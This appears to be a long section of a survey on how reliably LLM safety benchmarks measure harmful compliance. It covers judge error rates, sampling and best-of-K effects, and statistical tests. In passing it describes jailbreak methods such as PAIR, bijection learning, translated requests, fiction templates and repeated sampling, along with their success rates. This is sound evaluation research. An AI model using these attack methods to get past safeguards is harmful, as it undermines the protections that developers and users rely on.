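Every rate reported so far is calculated from the labels of a judge that passes some unsafe responses and flags some safe ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that a judge flags, so a judge with a TPR of 0.90 misses one in ten. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags. These two numbers are enough to work out how large a gap a judge could produce between two equally safe models.

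### From judge errors to a reported rate

Suppose a model truly gives harmful help on a share α of requests. The judge correctly flags TPR × α of all its responses. The remaining 1 − α of the responses are safe, and the judge wrongly flags a share FPR of those. Chouldechova and colleagues add the two parts to get the attack success rate (ASR) that a test will report on average:

expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

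The formula assumes one response per request and the same error rates for every response from a given model.

A judge can be poor without being unfair. If its TPR and FPR are the same for models A and B, subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

expected gap = (TPR − FPR)·(α_A − α_B).

Any judge that does better than guessing has a TPR above its FPR, so the multiplier lies between 0 and 1. A judge that flags 90% of unsafe responses and 10% of safe ones turns a true gap of 20 points into a reported gap of 16. Errors of this kind make models look more alike than they are. On average, they can't create or reverse a gap.

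The trouble starts when the error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each comply with exactly half of the harmful requests, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. The first model gets an expected ASR of 0.46 and the second gets 0.60. Only one pair of error rates fits each score:

- For the first model, the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR is 0.16, and 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46.
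- For the second, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.30, and 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60.

When the judge errs, it mostly misses unsafe responses from the first model and mostly flags safe responses from the second as unsafe. This produces a 14-point gap between equally safe models, and a validation report giving 80% accuracy for both would not reveal it.

The example also leads to a limit on the gap a judge can create. If the judge mislabels a share *e* of each model's responses, it can shift the gap by at most 2*e*. This happens when every error on one model is a false alarm and every error on the other is a miss, which makes one score too high by *e* and the other too low by *e*. A judge that is 80% accurate could in principle create a gap of 40 points, and one that is 95% accurate could create a gap of 10.

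### What 30.0% against 1.7% would require

In the FlagEval test of direct requests, the judge flagged 36 of 120 responses from DeepSeek-R1-0528 (30.0%) and 2 of 120 from gpt-oss-120b (1.7%). The table shows the smallest judge errors that could have produced those scores if the two models were equally safe, for several values of their shared true rate of unsafe responses.

| Shared true rate | Unsafe gpt-oss responses the judge must miss | Safe R1-0528 responses the judge must flag |
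|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0 of 2 | 34 of 118 (29%) |
| 5% | 4 of 6 (67%) | 30 of 114 (26%) |
| 10% | 10 of 12 (83%) | 24 of 108 (22%) |
| 20% | 22 of 24 (92%) | 12 of 96 (13%) |
| 30% | 34 of 36 (94%) | 0 of 84 |

Every row requires 34 wrong labels out of 240 (14%), all in the same direction. If the judge also made mistakes in the other direction, it would have to make even more in this one.

The judge flagged only 2 of gpt-oss's 120 responses, so it made at most two false alarms on that model. For judge error to explain the gap, either gpt-oss gave a lot of harmful help that the judge missed, or the judge was almost perfect on gpt-oss's safe responses and wrong about a quarter or more of R1-0528's. The second is possible because a flat refusal is easy to recognise, while a response that discusses the topic and withholds the dangerous part is much harder to label. If gpt-oss tends to refuse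 flatly and R1-0528 tends to give partial answers of this kind, false alarms would fall mainly on R1-0528.

The StrongREJECT rubric, which the FlagEval team used, also leans towards flagging. Nguyen and colleagues reprint it. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the rubric tells it to choose the higher rating when in doubt. With *r* = 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

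(1 − *r*)·(*specificity* + *convincingness* − 2) / 8.

Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a successful attack. A response with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and passes as safe, while one rated 3 and 4 scores 0.625 and counts as a successful attack. But the rubric treats a response with no specific, useful information as a refusal, which should keep a model that only talks around the topic from being marked unsafe.

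We can also use the 2*e* limit to calculate how often the judge would have to be wrong to create each of the other gaps between two equally safe models. The share of wrong labels would have to be half the gap, with every error widening it.

| Comparison | Reported rates | Gap in points | Labels that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (April) and gpt-oss-120b, jailbreaks, FlagEval | 63.5% and 0.0% | 63.5 | 32% |
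| Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, conversations, Cisco | 86.18% and 39.66% | 46.5 | 23% |
| R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, direct, FlagEval | 30.0% and 1.7% | 28.3 | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K2.5, jailbreaks, *ForesightSafety Bench* | 18.00% and 0.73% | 17.3 | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, single messages, Cisco | 12.70% and 6.35% | 6.4 | 3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-120b, direct, FlagEval | 5.8% and 1.7% | 4.1 | 2% |
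| DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, jailbreaks, *ForesightSafety Bench* | 9.60% and 8.80% | 0.8 | 0.4% |

The gaps in the bottom three rows are small enough for an ordinary judge to have produced them. Whether a judge could also have produced the larger gaps depends on how inaccurate judges are.

### How often judges are wrong

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) measured both error rates for four open safety judges by comparing each judge's labels with human labels on 100 responses, half safe and half unsafe according to a majority of three annotators. The two right-hand columns below show the formula's results with these error rates, for a model that truly gives harmful help on 30% of requests and for one that does so on 2%.

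| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Score if the true rate is 30% | Score if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 42% | 23% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 10% | 22% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 12% | 37% | 14% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 38% | 14% |

Two studies that tested the same model with different judges from this list could report rates of 22% and 42%, and neither would be close to the true rate.

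The last column shows that false alarms dominate a safe model's score, because almost all of its responses are safe. However, these error rates can't apply to every test. With a false alarm rate of 10%, no model could average below 10%, yet several models in *ForesightSafety Bench* scored 0.33% on direct requests. The safe half of the audit set probably contains many borderline responses, while real test runs contain mostly plain refusals.

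Eiras and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the 100 responses as bullet points, as formal news and as a story, without changing what they disclosed. New human labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time, but the judges' labels changed more. When the responses were rewritten as stories, the share of unsafe responses that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%. The miss rate rose by 20 percentage points for ShieldGemma, to 70%, and by 10 points for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3's miss rate hardly changed, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

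This is the closest existing measurement of the problem in the 0.46 and 0.60 example, because developers' models also differ in style. If two models both have a true rate of 30%, but one writes in the original style and the other in the storytelling style, the HarmBench classifier's error rates give expected scores of 42% and 29%. So a difference in style alone can produce a 13-point gap. That gap is probably near the top of the plausible range, since few models answer a request for malware with a short story unless a jailbreak prompts them to. The figures are also rough, because each half of the set has only 50 responses.

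The same audit can put the 30.0% and 1.7% under strain. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Leaving aside deliberate attacks on the judge, the highest false alarm rate that Eiras and colleagues found was 22%, and the highest miss rate was 70%. If the judge's only errors were false alarms at that rate on R1-0528 and misses at that rate on gpt-oss, the true rates would be 10% for R1-0528 and about 6% for gpt-oss. The gap would shrink from 28 points to about 5, and gpt-oss would still have the lower rate. No single judge in the audit had both problems, so this case is more extreme than the evidence supports. Even in this case, errors of the observed size could account for most of the gap but not all of it.

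#### The audit with the most human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a larger audit by a team mostly from the Technical University of Munich and Mila in Montreal, seems to support a much more pessimistic view of judges. The team collected about 6,600 human labels. They attacked four open-weight models (Gemma 3 1B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B) with 100 HarmBench requests, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to automated prompt search. People rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

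The audit's figures conflict. It gives the total number of labelled responses as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first matches its statement that the team labelled 2,370 responses and contractors another 4,272. More seriously, it reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, although 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. Either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts look more reliable, because the audit also says the number of responses falls from the lowest harm rating to the highest.

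The team ran a version of the StrongREJECT judge over all the responses and sent only those it flagged to human labellers. The labels therefore give the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. Precision was 22% if the counts are right and 78% if the percentages are right.

Precision can't be put into the formula in place of TPR or FPR. Nobody labelled the responses that the judge had passed, so the audit doesn't show how many harmful ones it missed, or how many safe ones it correctly left alone. What precision does allow is a partial correction. The correctly flagged responses make up TPR·α of the total, so

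ASR × precision = TPR·α,

which is never more than the true rate α. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses this correction to show that reported attack success rates can be badly inflated. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after correction. But the correction removes false alarms without adding back the misses, so it can only push a score down.

If the judge's precision on R1-0528 were 22%, about 8 of the model's 36 flagged responses would be harmful. If both of gpt-oss's flagged responses were harmful, the gap would again be about 5 points. If the judge's precision were the same for both models, both rates would shrink by the same factor, and R1-0528's would still be 18 times gpt-oss's.

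There is little reason to expect the 22% to carry over, though, because precision depends on how often the tested model misbehaves as well as on the judge. If a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of safe ones, 89% of its flags are correct when 30% of responses are harmful, but only 15% are correct when 1% are harmful. Precision drops sharply in cases like one of the audit's attacks, which drew up to 10,000 responses per request, most of them refusals.

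The audit gets its title from a second measurement. The team took an equal number of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, 2,746 in all, and asked four other judges to label them. The paper reports their average accuracy as 57% in one passage and 53% in another, where guessing would score 50%. Again, the set included only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already rated harmful, rightly or wrongly. That removed the easy refusals, so near-random accuracy on this set doesn't mean near-random accuracy on a normal test.

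The judges' accuracy depended on which model wrote the response, which is the more useful result for comparing developers. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Overall, the smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge. Qwen3-32B is the only model in the audit from the families compared here, so the audit doesn't show how a judge's errors differ between Qwen3, DeepSeek, Kimi and gpt-oss.

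### What happens when the judge changes

Comparing several judges on the same test, without asking which is right, also shows the judge's influence. Nguyen and colleagues got the 96.0% and 2.7% for translated requests this way. Their third judge, a small classifier trained on human preferences between answers, gave 62.7% on the same attack.

Which judge is stricter depends on the attack. When an attack wrapped the request in layers of science fiction, the classifier never counted it as successful, but the rubric judge did 37.3% of the time. For the translated requests, the classifier counted far more attacks as successful than the rubric judge did.

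The most relevant numbers for this topic are the averages for each model across all eight attacks:

| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3 minus Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% | 28.8 points |
| Classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% | 3.0 points |
| Rubric judge | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% | 13.3 points |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but the gap between Qwen3-8B and Llama 2-7B ranges from 3 points with the classifier to 29 with keyword matching. The rubric judge is the most credible of the three because it checks whether a response answers the request, but Nguyen and colleagues did not validate it against independent human labels. Their only check was an informal reading of responses to unmodified requests, which put the success rate at about 42%, compared with 50% for the rubric judge, 80% for the classifier and 100%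 for keyword matching.

Changing the judge can also change the order of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and others in which the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge. The closest case among the open reasoning models is in the FlagEval team's results, where the April and July versions of Qwen3-235B swapped places when GPT-4.1-mini replaced the StrongREJECT judge, though the swap may be a clerical error.

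Chouldechova and colleagues also collect reasons to expect errors that differ by model. The same jailbreak study reported that both judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual safe responses for harmful ones, which seldom happened with other models. HarmBench found that attack success fell as responses got longer. Adding words to the end of a harmful answer shouldn't make it harmless, so the judge's errors probably vary with length, which is a worry for reasoning models because they can write a lot. Other researchers have found that language models favour their own output when judging. Cisco used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to score conversations with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but it's unclear whether this preference extends to a much later model from the same company, or makes a judge more lenient about harm.

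#### Disagreement depends on the kind of harm

Judges disagree much more about some harms than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models about 350 requests with GPT-4o-mini's responses. Some requests involved violence, crime and similar harms, and the rest asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The judges were fairly close on the first group. On the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other five mostly didn't.

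The judges' verdicts on the same response also sometimes changed when the team translated it into five other languages. The team measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When judging whether responses were safe, five of the six judges scored between 0.50 and 0.80 on violence and the sixth scored 0.37. On regulated advice, the five judges with a computable score ranged from 0.09 to 0.58. Raw agreement was above 80% in all of these cases, because a judge that labels nearly everything safe will give matching verdicts most of the time. Reporting only raw agreement between a judge and human labellers can hide the same problem.

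Tests of whether a model gives harmful help with weapons or cybercrime should therefore be more trustworthy than tests with a large share of legal, medical or political requests. This fits the disagreement over misinformation between the FlagEval team and Tong and colleagues.

Small changes in presentation can change a judge's verdict, even on obvious harms. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, tested four judges on variations of responses from four benchmarks and found that none was reliable on all of them. On HarmBench, the judges were generally robust but did worst when only the layout changed, for example through added blank lines or indentation. The study used ten HarmBench responses, so one changed label moves a result by 10 points. It is therefore better evidence that layout matters than of how much it matters.

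#### More votes don't help much

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether taking several votes makes judgments of general answer quality more accurate. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time on a set of tricky comparisons, and a majority of five votes from the same model was right 48.2% of the time. Errors were highly correlated across votes, at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors had been independent.

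*A Coin Flip for Safety* found similar results for harm judgments. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong label. When all the other judges had mislabelled a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. Agreement between two or three judges is therefore weaker evidence of a gap than it appears, especially if the judges are models of the same generation given the same instructions.

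It is better to measure the judge's errors separately for each model under test and correct the scores, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. An overall agreement figure isn't enough. Even if GPT-4o's 85% to 99% agreement with human labellers in *SafeRBench* held for each model, the 2*e* limit would still allow an artificial gap of up to 2 points at 99% agreement and up to 30 points at 85%.

### The final answer, the reasoning trace or both

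A judge can be accurate about the text it reads and still give a misleading score, if it reads a different part of the response for one model than for another. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, separate three options. Each asks whether some text gives substantive help with the harmful request:

- **Ans** applies the question to the final answer only.
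- **Any** applies it to the trace and to the answer in two separate calls, and counts the response as unsafe if either call returns "unsafe".
- **Full** applies it once, to the whole response.

For responses that have a final answer, Any can't be lower than Ans, because it also counts cases where the trace gives harmful help and the answer doesn't. Some of that increase will be judge error. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe texts and its errors on the trace and the answer are independent, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of safe responses that include a trace. If a model writes no trace, the judge checks only the answer, so the rate stays at 5%.

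Any is thus tilted against models that reason, and data from Latif and colleagues show the effect of the choice of measure. They ran four small Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with the reasoning trace on and off, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the results. The 8-billion model's Ans rate was 20.0% with the trace and 18.3% without, a difference that could be chance. The Any rate was at least 5.2 points higher with the trace at every size, far more than chance would explain. For the same responses from the 8-billion model, Any therefore suggests that the trace makes the model less safe, while Ans shows no clear effect. No human checked the labels.

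The Full rate can fall outside the range of the other two. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B, had an Ans rate of 16.6% and a Full rate of 15.4%. One possible reason is that the judge may label a worrying trace followed by a refusal as a refusal overall. The two averages also cover slightly different responses, because Ans leaves out those in which the model never reached a final answer.

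The right option depends on what the score is for. Latif and colleagues argue that a test should judge the trace as well as the answer, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its trace, whereas commercial services usually hide it. Their argument is convincing if the concern is a malicious user, but less so for a company that plans to show its customers only the final answer. Ans is the natural measure for that company.

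For these model families, the choice of text to judge could change the size of a gap and possibly its direction. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss's trace directly, so judging the trace could lower gpt-oss's safety score more than that of a model whose developer trained the trace to look safe. Reporting Ans and Any side by side for each model is cleanest, because if one model leads on both, the choice of text can't explain its lead.

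### Harmful requests that are not harmful

The last source of error is in the requests. The StrongREJECT rubric doesn't score whether the information in a response is dangerous, so a harmless request can produce a wrong result even when the judge works as intended. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues found the request "how do adult content creators manage their online presence?" in the set of 160 prompts mentioned earlier. A good answer to it gets the same score as good instructions for making a weapon.

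The effect on a gap follows from a small extension of the formula. Let *q* be the share of test requests that are harmless, and *c* the share of those that the model answers, with the judge counting every such answer as a success. With an otherwise perfect judge, the reported rate is

(1 − *q*)·α + *q*·*c*.

Suppose a fifth of the requests are harmless, and two models both give harmful help on 10% of the rest. If the first model answers all the harmless requests and the judge marks those answers as harmful, its measured harm rate is 0.8 × 10% + 20%, or 28%. If the second model refuses them all, its rate is 8%. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the harmless requests.

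If both models answer all the harmless questions, both scores rise by 20 points and a true gap between them shrinks by a fifth. This could explain the identical pharmacy scores in *ForesightSafety Bench*.

High success rates without any attack are a warning sign of a faulty test. On the set of 160, Llama 2-7B, one of the more cautious models of its time, had a 31% success rate on the unmodified prompts. In some categories, such as adult content, rates reached 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence of such a fault.

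People and models also disagree about which requests are harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked their six judges to label the requests themselves, every judge called fewer than 10% of the violence and crime requests safe. For the advice and automated-decision requests, the share called safe ranged from 13% for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 81% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Gemma put 59% of these requests in a middle category for requests with both harmless and harmful uses.

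Even a set of plainly harmful requests can cover fewer topics than its size suggests. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests that earlier researchers had selected from a larger benchmark to remove near-duplicates. The selection still includes three requests for help making a bomb or other explosive and three about breaking into government databases. A model that handles one of these topics unusually well or badly gains or loses several points because of that topic alone.

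Dropping every request that all the models answer would remove harmless requests, but also dangerous ones that no developer has trained its model to refuse. Someone has to read the requests to tell the two kinds apart. The FlagEval team had people check and edit its 120 direct requests, so harmless questions are unlikely to explain the gap between R1-0528 and gpt-oss.

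## How much do sampling settings, number of attempts and chance matter?

Even with a perfect judge, running the same safety test twice usually gives different scores, because a language model picks each next word partly at random. Testers decide how random that choice is and how many responses to draw for each request. The amount of randomness seems to change a score very little within the range that developers recommend, but the number of responses can change it by 50 points.

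### Recommended settings

Besides temperature, three settings limit which words the model can pick. Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to a set total. Top-k restricts it to a fixed number of the most likely words, and min-p drops words that are much less likely than the top one.

| Model | Temperature | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.6 | Top-p 0.95, top-k 20 to 40, min-p 0 |
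| Qwen3, thinking on | 0.6 | Top-p 0.95, top-k 20, min-p 0 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.7 | Top-p 0.8, top-k 20, min-p 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 | Anything from 0.5 to 0.7 is acceptable |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.6 | The value in DeepSeek's own app |
| Kimi K3 | 1.0 | The value in Moonshot AI's own evaluations |

Qwen also warns QwQ users against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next word, which is equivalent to using a temperature of zero. Qwen repeats the warning in capital letters for Qwen3, and DeepSeek gives the same reason for its recommended temperature range.

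Not all testers follow this advice. Gao and colleagues used recommended settings, while the FlagEval team used one set from a maths benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with Qwen's recommended settings but ran Llama 2 and Vicuna at a temperature of 0.8, so differences between Qwen3-8B and the other two models may partly reflect temperature. Latif and colleagues used greedy decoding in their audit of small open models, including Qwen3. Testers often choose greedy decoding because it should make results repeatable, but Qwen advises against using it with Qwen3.

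The best evidence on temperature suggests that sampling settings matter little when a test draws one response per request. Latif and colleagues varied the temperature of a non-reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and tested it on two public sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Between temperatures of 0 and 1.0, the unsafe rate stayed between 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and between 5.2% and 6.0% on AILuminate. At 1.3, the rates rose to 8.3% and 14.1%, respectively. At 1.6, the model's output had largely broken down, and SORRY-Bench's own judge found no harmful help.

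All the recommended temperatures in the table fall in the flat part of that range. If reasoning models behave like OLMo, running one model at 0.6 and another at 1.0 would shift the gap between them by about a point. They may not, because a reasoning trace contains thousands of random choices before the answer starts, and the sweep covered only one model.

### One attempt or many

A one-shot rate counts success on a single response per request. A best-of-K rate counts a request as a success if any of K responses succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

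1 − (1 − *p*)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a request for which each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01. In 90 attempts on the same model, at least one succeeds about 60% of the time.

The formula also shows how the number of attempts affects the gap between two models. Suppose model A gives harmful help on 1% of attempts at every request, and model B on 5%.

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
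|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 30.6 |
| 90 | 59.5% | 99.0% | 39.5 |
| 400 | 98.2% | 100.0% | 1.8 |

Depending on the number of attempts, the same two models could appear almost equally safe, very different, or almost equally unsafe. Their order stays the same here only because every request is equally difficult. Suppose instead that model C always complies with the same tenth of requests and never with the rest. Its rate is 10% however many times the tester asks. Model B's rate is 5% on one attempt, so it looks safer than C, but its rate reaches 92% on 50 attempts.

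Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature can spread a model's harmful responses across more requests. They were checking an earlier study's claim that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. They drew 49 responses from the Llama 2 chat models to each of 100 harmful requests, under each of 49 combinations of settings. The one-shot rate, which is the share of all responses that were harmful, stayed near 0.2 under almost all combinations and changed only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate, which is the share of requests that got at least one harmful response, rose with temperature.

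At higher temperatures, many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, while more requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the best-of-49 rate rose because a small chance repeated 49 times often produces a success.

Sending the same prompt many times can succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 "harmful" prompts discussed earlier, unmodified, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts, compared with 31% for one attempt in the original study. The best jailbreak in that study reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies' judges were not identical, and many of the prompts are harmless, so the 83% reflects the effect of counting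 any success in 50 attempts more than it reflects how dangerous the model is.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at an ordinary temperature. In their main benchmark, none of 50 unmodified harmful requests succeeded against Llama 2-7B under any of the three judges. When they sent each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the success rate rose to 50% under the rubric judge. If all the requests were equally difficult, a success probability of 0.7% per attempt would produce that rate.

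Some of that increase comes from judge error, because each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to wrongly flag a safe response. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100, so a model that never misbehaves could be recorded as failing on 63% of prompts when each is tried 100 times. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent and unrelated text among the repeated responses. Repeated asking probably does get past some refusals, but the exact rate is doubtful.

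The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a science-fiction template by 32 points when rewriting could produce up to 25 responses and the template produced one. When Nguyen and colleagues gave both methods at most five responses, rewriting trailed by 50 points. They also reduced rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

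#### Best, average and combined results

Attacks also have settings, and reporting only the most successful setting has a similar effect to best-of-K. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. One was PAIR, in which a second model keeps refining the request in response to the target's answers. They ran it with three sets of instructions and one to three rounds of refinement, giving nine variants. The other was bijection learning, which teaches the target a code and then sends the request in that code. They tried 36 variants of it.

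| Attack and model | Best variant | Average variant | Any variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The "any variant" column for PAIR counts a request as broken if any of the three sets of instructions worked after three rounds. Maple and colleagues argue that papers should publish all three figures, because the best variant overstates how well an attack typically works and understates how many requests it can eventually break. With 36 variants an attacker also gets 36 attempts, so if a model's responses vary between runs, some of the successes in the last column may come from asking again.

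Whether Mistral-7B or Qwen3-0.6B looks safer depends on the evaluator's choice of attack, and the size of the gap depends on both the attack and the scoring method. Under bijection learning, Qwen3 looks safer by 29 points on the best variant, 9 on the average and 15 on any variant. Under PAIR, Mistral looks safer by 6, 12 and 5 points on the same measures.

The same choice between a typical attack and an especially good one probably explains most of the difference between the FlagEval and NIST jailbreak rates for R1-0528. Either kind of rate can give a fair comparison if every model is tested the same way.

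### How much of a gap is luck?

The FlagEval team's 120 direct requests are a sample of all the harmful requests they could have written, and another 120 would have given somewhat different scores. A 95% confidence interval indicates how much scores vary between samples, since intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

The textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It works badly near zero, giving a range of −0.6% to 4.0% for two unsafe responses out of 120. The Wilson interval, which Latif and colleagues use, avoids impossible values. For an observed rate *p̂* on *n* requests, with *z* = 1.96, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

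[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Model | Unsafe responses out of 120 | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 2 | 1.7% | 0.5% to 5.9% |
| One more unsafe response | 3 | 2.5% | 0.9% to 7.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7 | 5.8% | 2.9% to 11.6% |
| Qwen3-235B (July), thinking | 11 | 9.2% | 5.2% to 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 36 | 30.0% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

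Even if gpt-oss were at the top of its interval and R1-0528 at the bottom of its own, almost 17 points would separate them. By contrast, the intervals for two and three unsafe responses are nearly the same. gpt-oss's scores at low and medium reasoning effort differed from its high-effort score by at most one response, so the FlagEval test can't show whether more effort makes it slightly safer.

Small samples are a bigger problem for small gaps. Suppose one model's true unsafe rate is 5% and another's is 10%, and a tester wants an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the two sets of responses are independent, the number of requests needed per model is approximately

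*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05²,

which is about 430. With 120 requests per model, the same calculation requires the second rate to be about 16%. CAISI's cyber test had 30 requests, and a model that refused all 30 could still have a true rate of up to 11%.

Cisco's test with 1,024 single messages found a gap of 6.4 points between Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. The gap is about five times its standard error, so the sample was large enough to make chance a very unlikely explanation. Judge error could still explain the gap, and a larger sample would not have ruled that out.

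#### Testing the same requests

Researchers usually send every model the same requests, which allows a paired test. The test counts the *b* requests where only the first model was unsafe and the *c* where only the second was, and ignores the rest. If the models were equally safe, each counted request would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often *b* + *c* tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

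Pairing usually makes a test more sensitive, because it removes the variation caused by some requests being harder than others. Latif and colleagues give an example from a maths test they ran to check that safety training hadn't damaged a model's reasoning. Only the original model solved 16 of the 200 problems, and only the retrained version solved another 6. The paired test gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) of 0.052, compared with 0.088 for a test that ignores the pairing.

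A paired test, which compares two models on the same requests, can greatly reduce the number of requests needed. If a model with a 5% failure rate fails only on requests that a model with a 10% failure rate also fails on, a paired test needs about 160 requests instead of 430. If their failures are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number.

A paired test normally needs the result for each request, but the FlagEval totals alone are enough to bound the p-value. The p-value is lowest if the other model also responded unsafely to the two requests where gpt-oss did, and highest if it responded safely to both.

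- For R1-0528, the p-value is below one in a million either way.
- For the July version of Qwen3-235B, it lies between 0.004 and 0.023, so the 7.5-point gap is probably not luck, even though the two Wilson intervals overlap.
- For Qwen3-Next-80B, it lies between 0.06 and 0.18, so the 4-point gap could easily be luck.

This test can't separate two models at the 5% level if their totals differ by five or fewer responses, whatever the overlap. It therefore can't separate R1-0528 from the April Qwen3 on cybercrime, where they differ by five responses, or from DeepSeek V3.1 on the full set, where they differ by four.

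Each of these p-values is for a single comparison. A study that compares 20 pairs of equally safe models would produce, on average, about one p-value below 0.05. Latif and colleagues therefore also report a stricter threshold, 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons.

#### Running the same test twice

Intervals and paired tests based on one response per request also depend on which response the model happened to give. Latif and colleagues found that this variation can change the ranking of models even with greedy decoding, which in theory gives the same response every time. They compared VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with three versions they had retrained to be safer. One was trained with reinforcement learning and two with evolution strategies, which try random changes to a model's weights and move towards those that score best. One of those two also used an "anchor" to keep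 the weights close to the original.

All four models received the same 200 harmful requests twice, with matching recorded settings. A later run of the same requests collected eight responses to each at a temperature of 0.6. The table shows the share of responses judged unsafe. Five votes from the same judge decided each label in the second run.

| Version | Greedy, first run | Greedy, second run | Eight responses each |
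|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.0% | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| Evolution strategies | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| Evolution strategies with anchor | 5.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 5.5% | 15.2% |

The reinforcement learning version was third safest in the first greedy run and safest in the second. With eight responses per request, it was almost level with the original model. Someone who ran the greedy test only once could have published either ranking in good faith.

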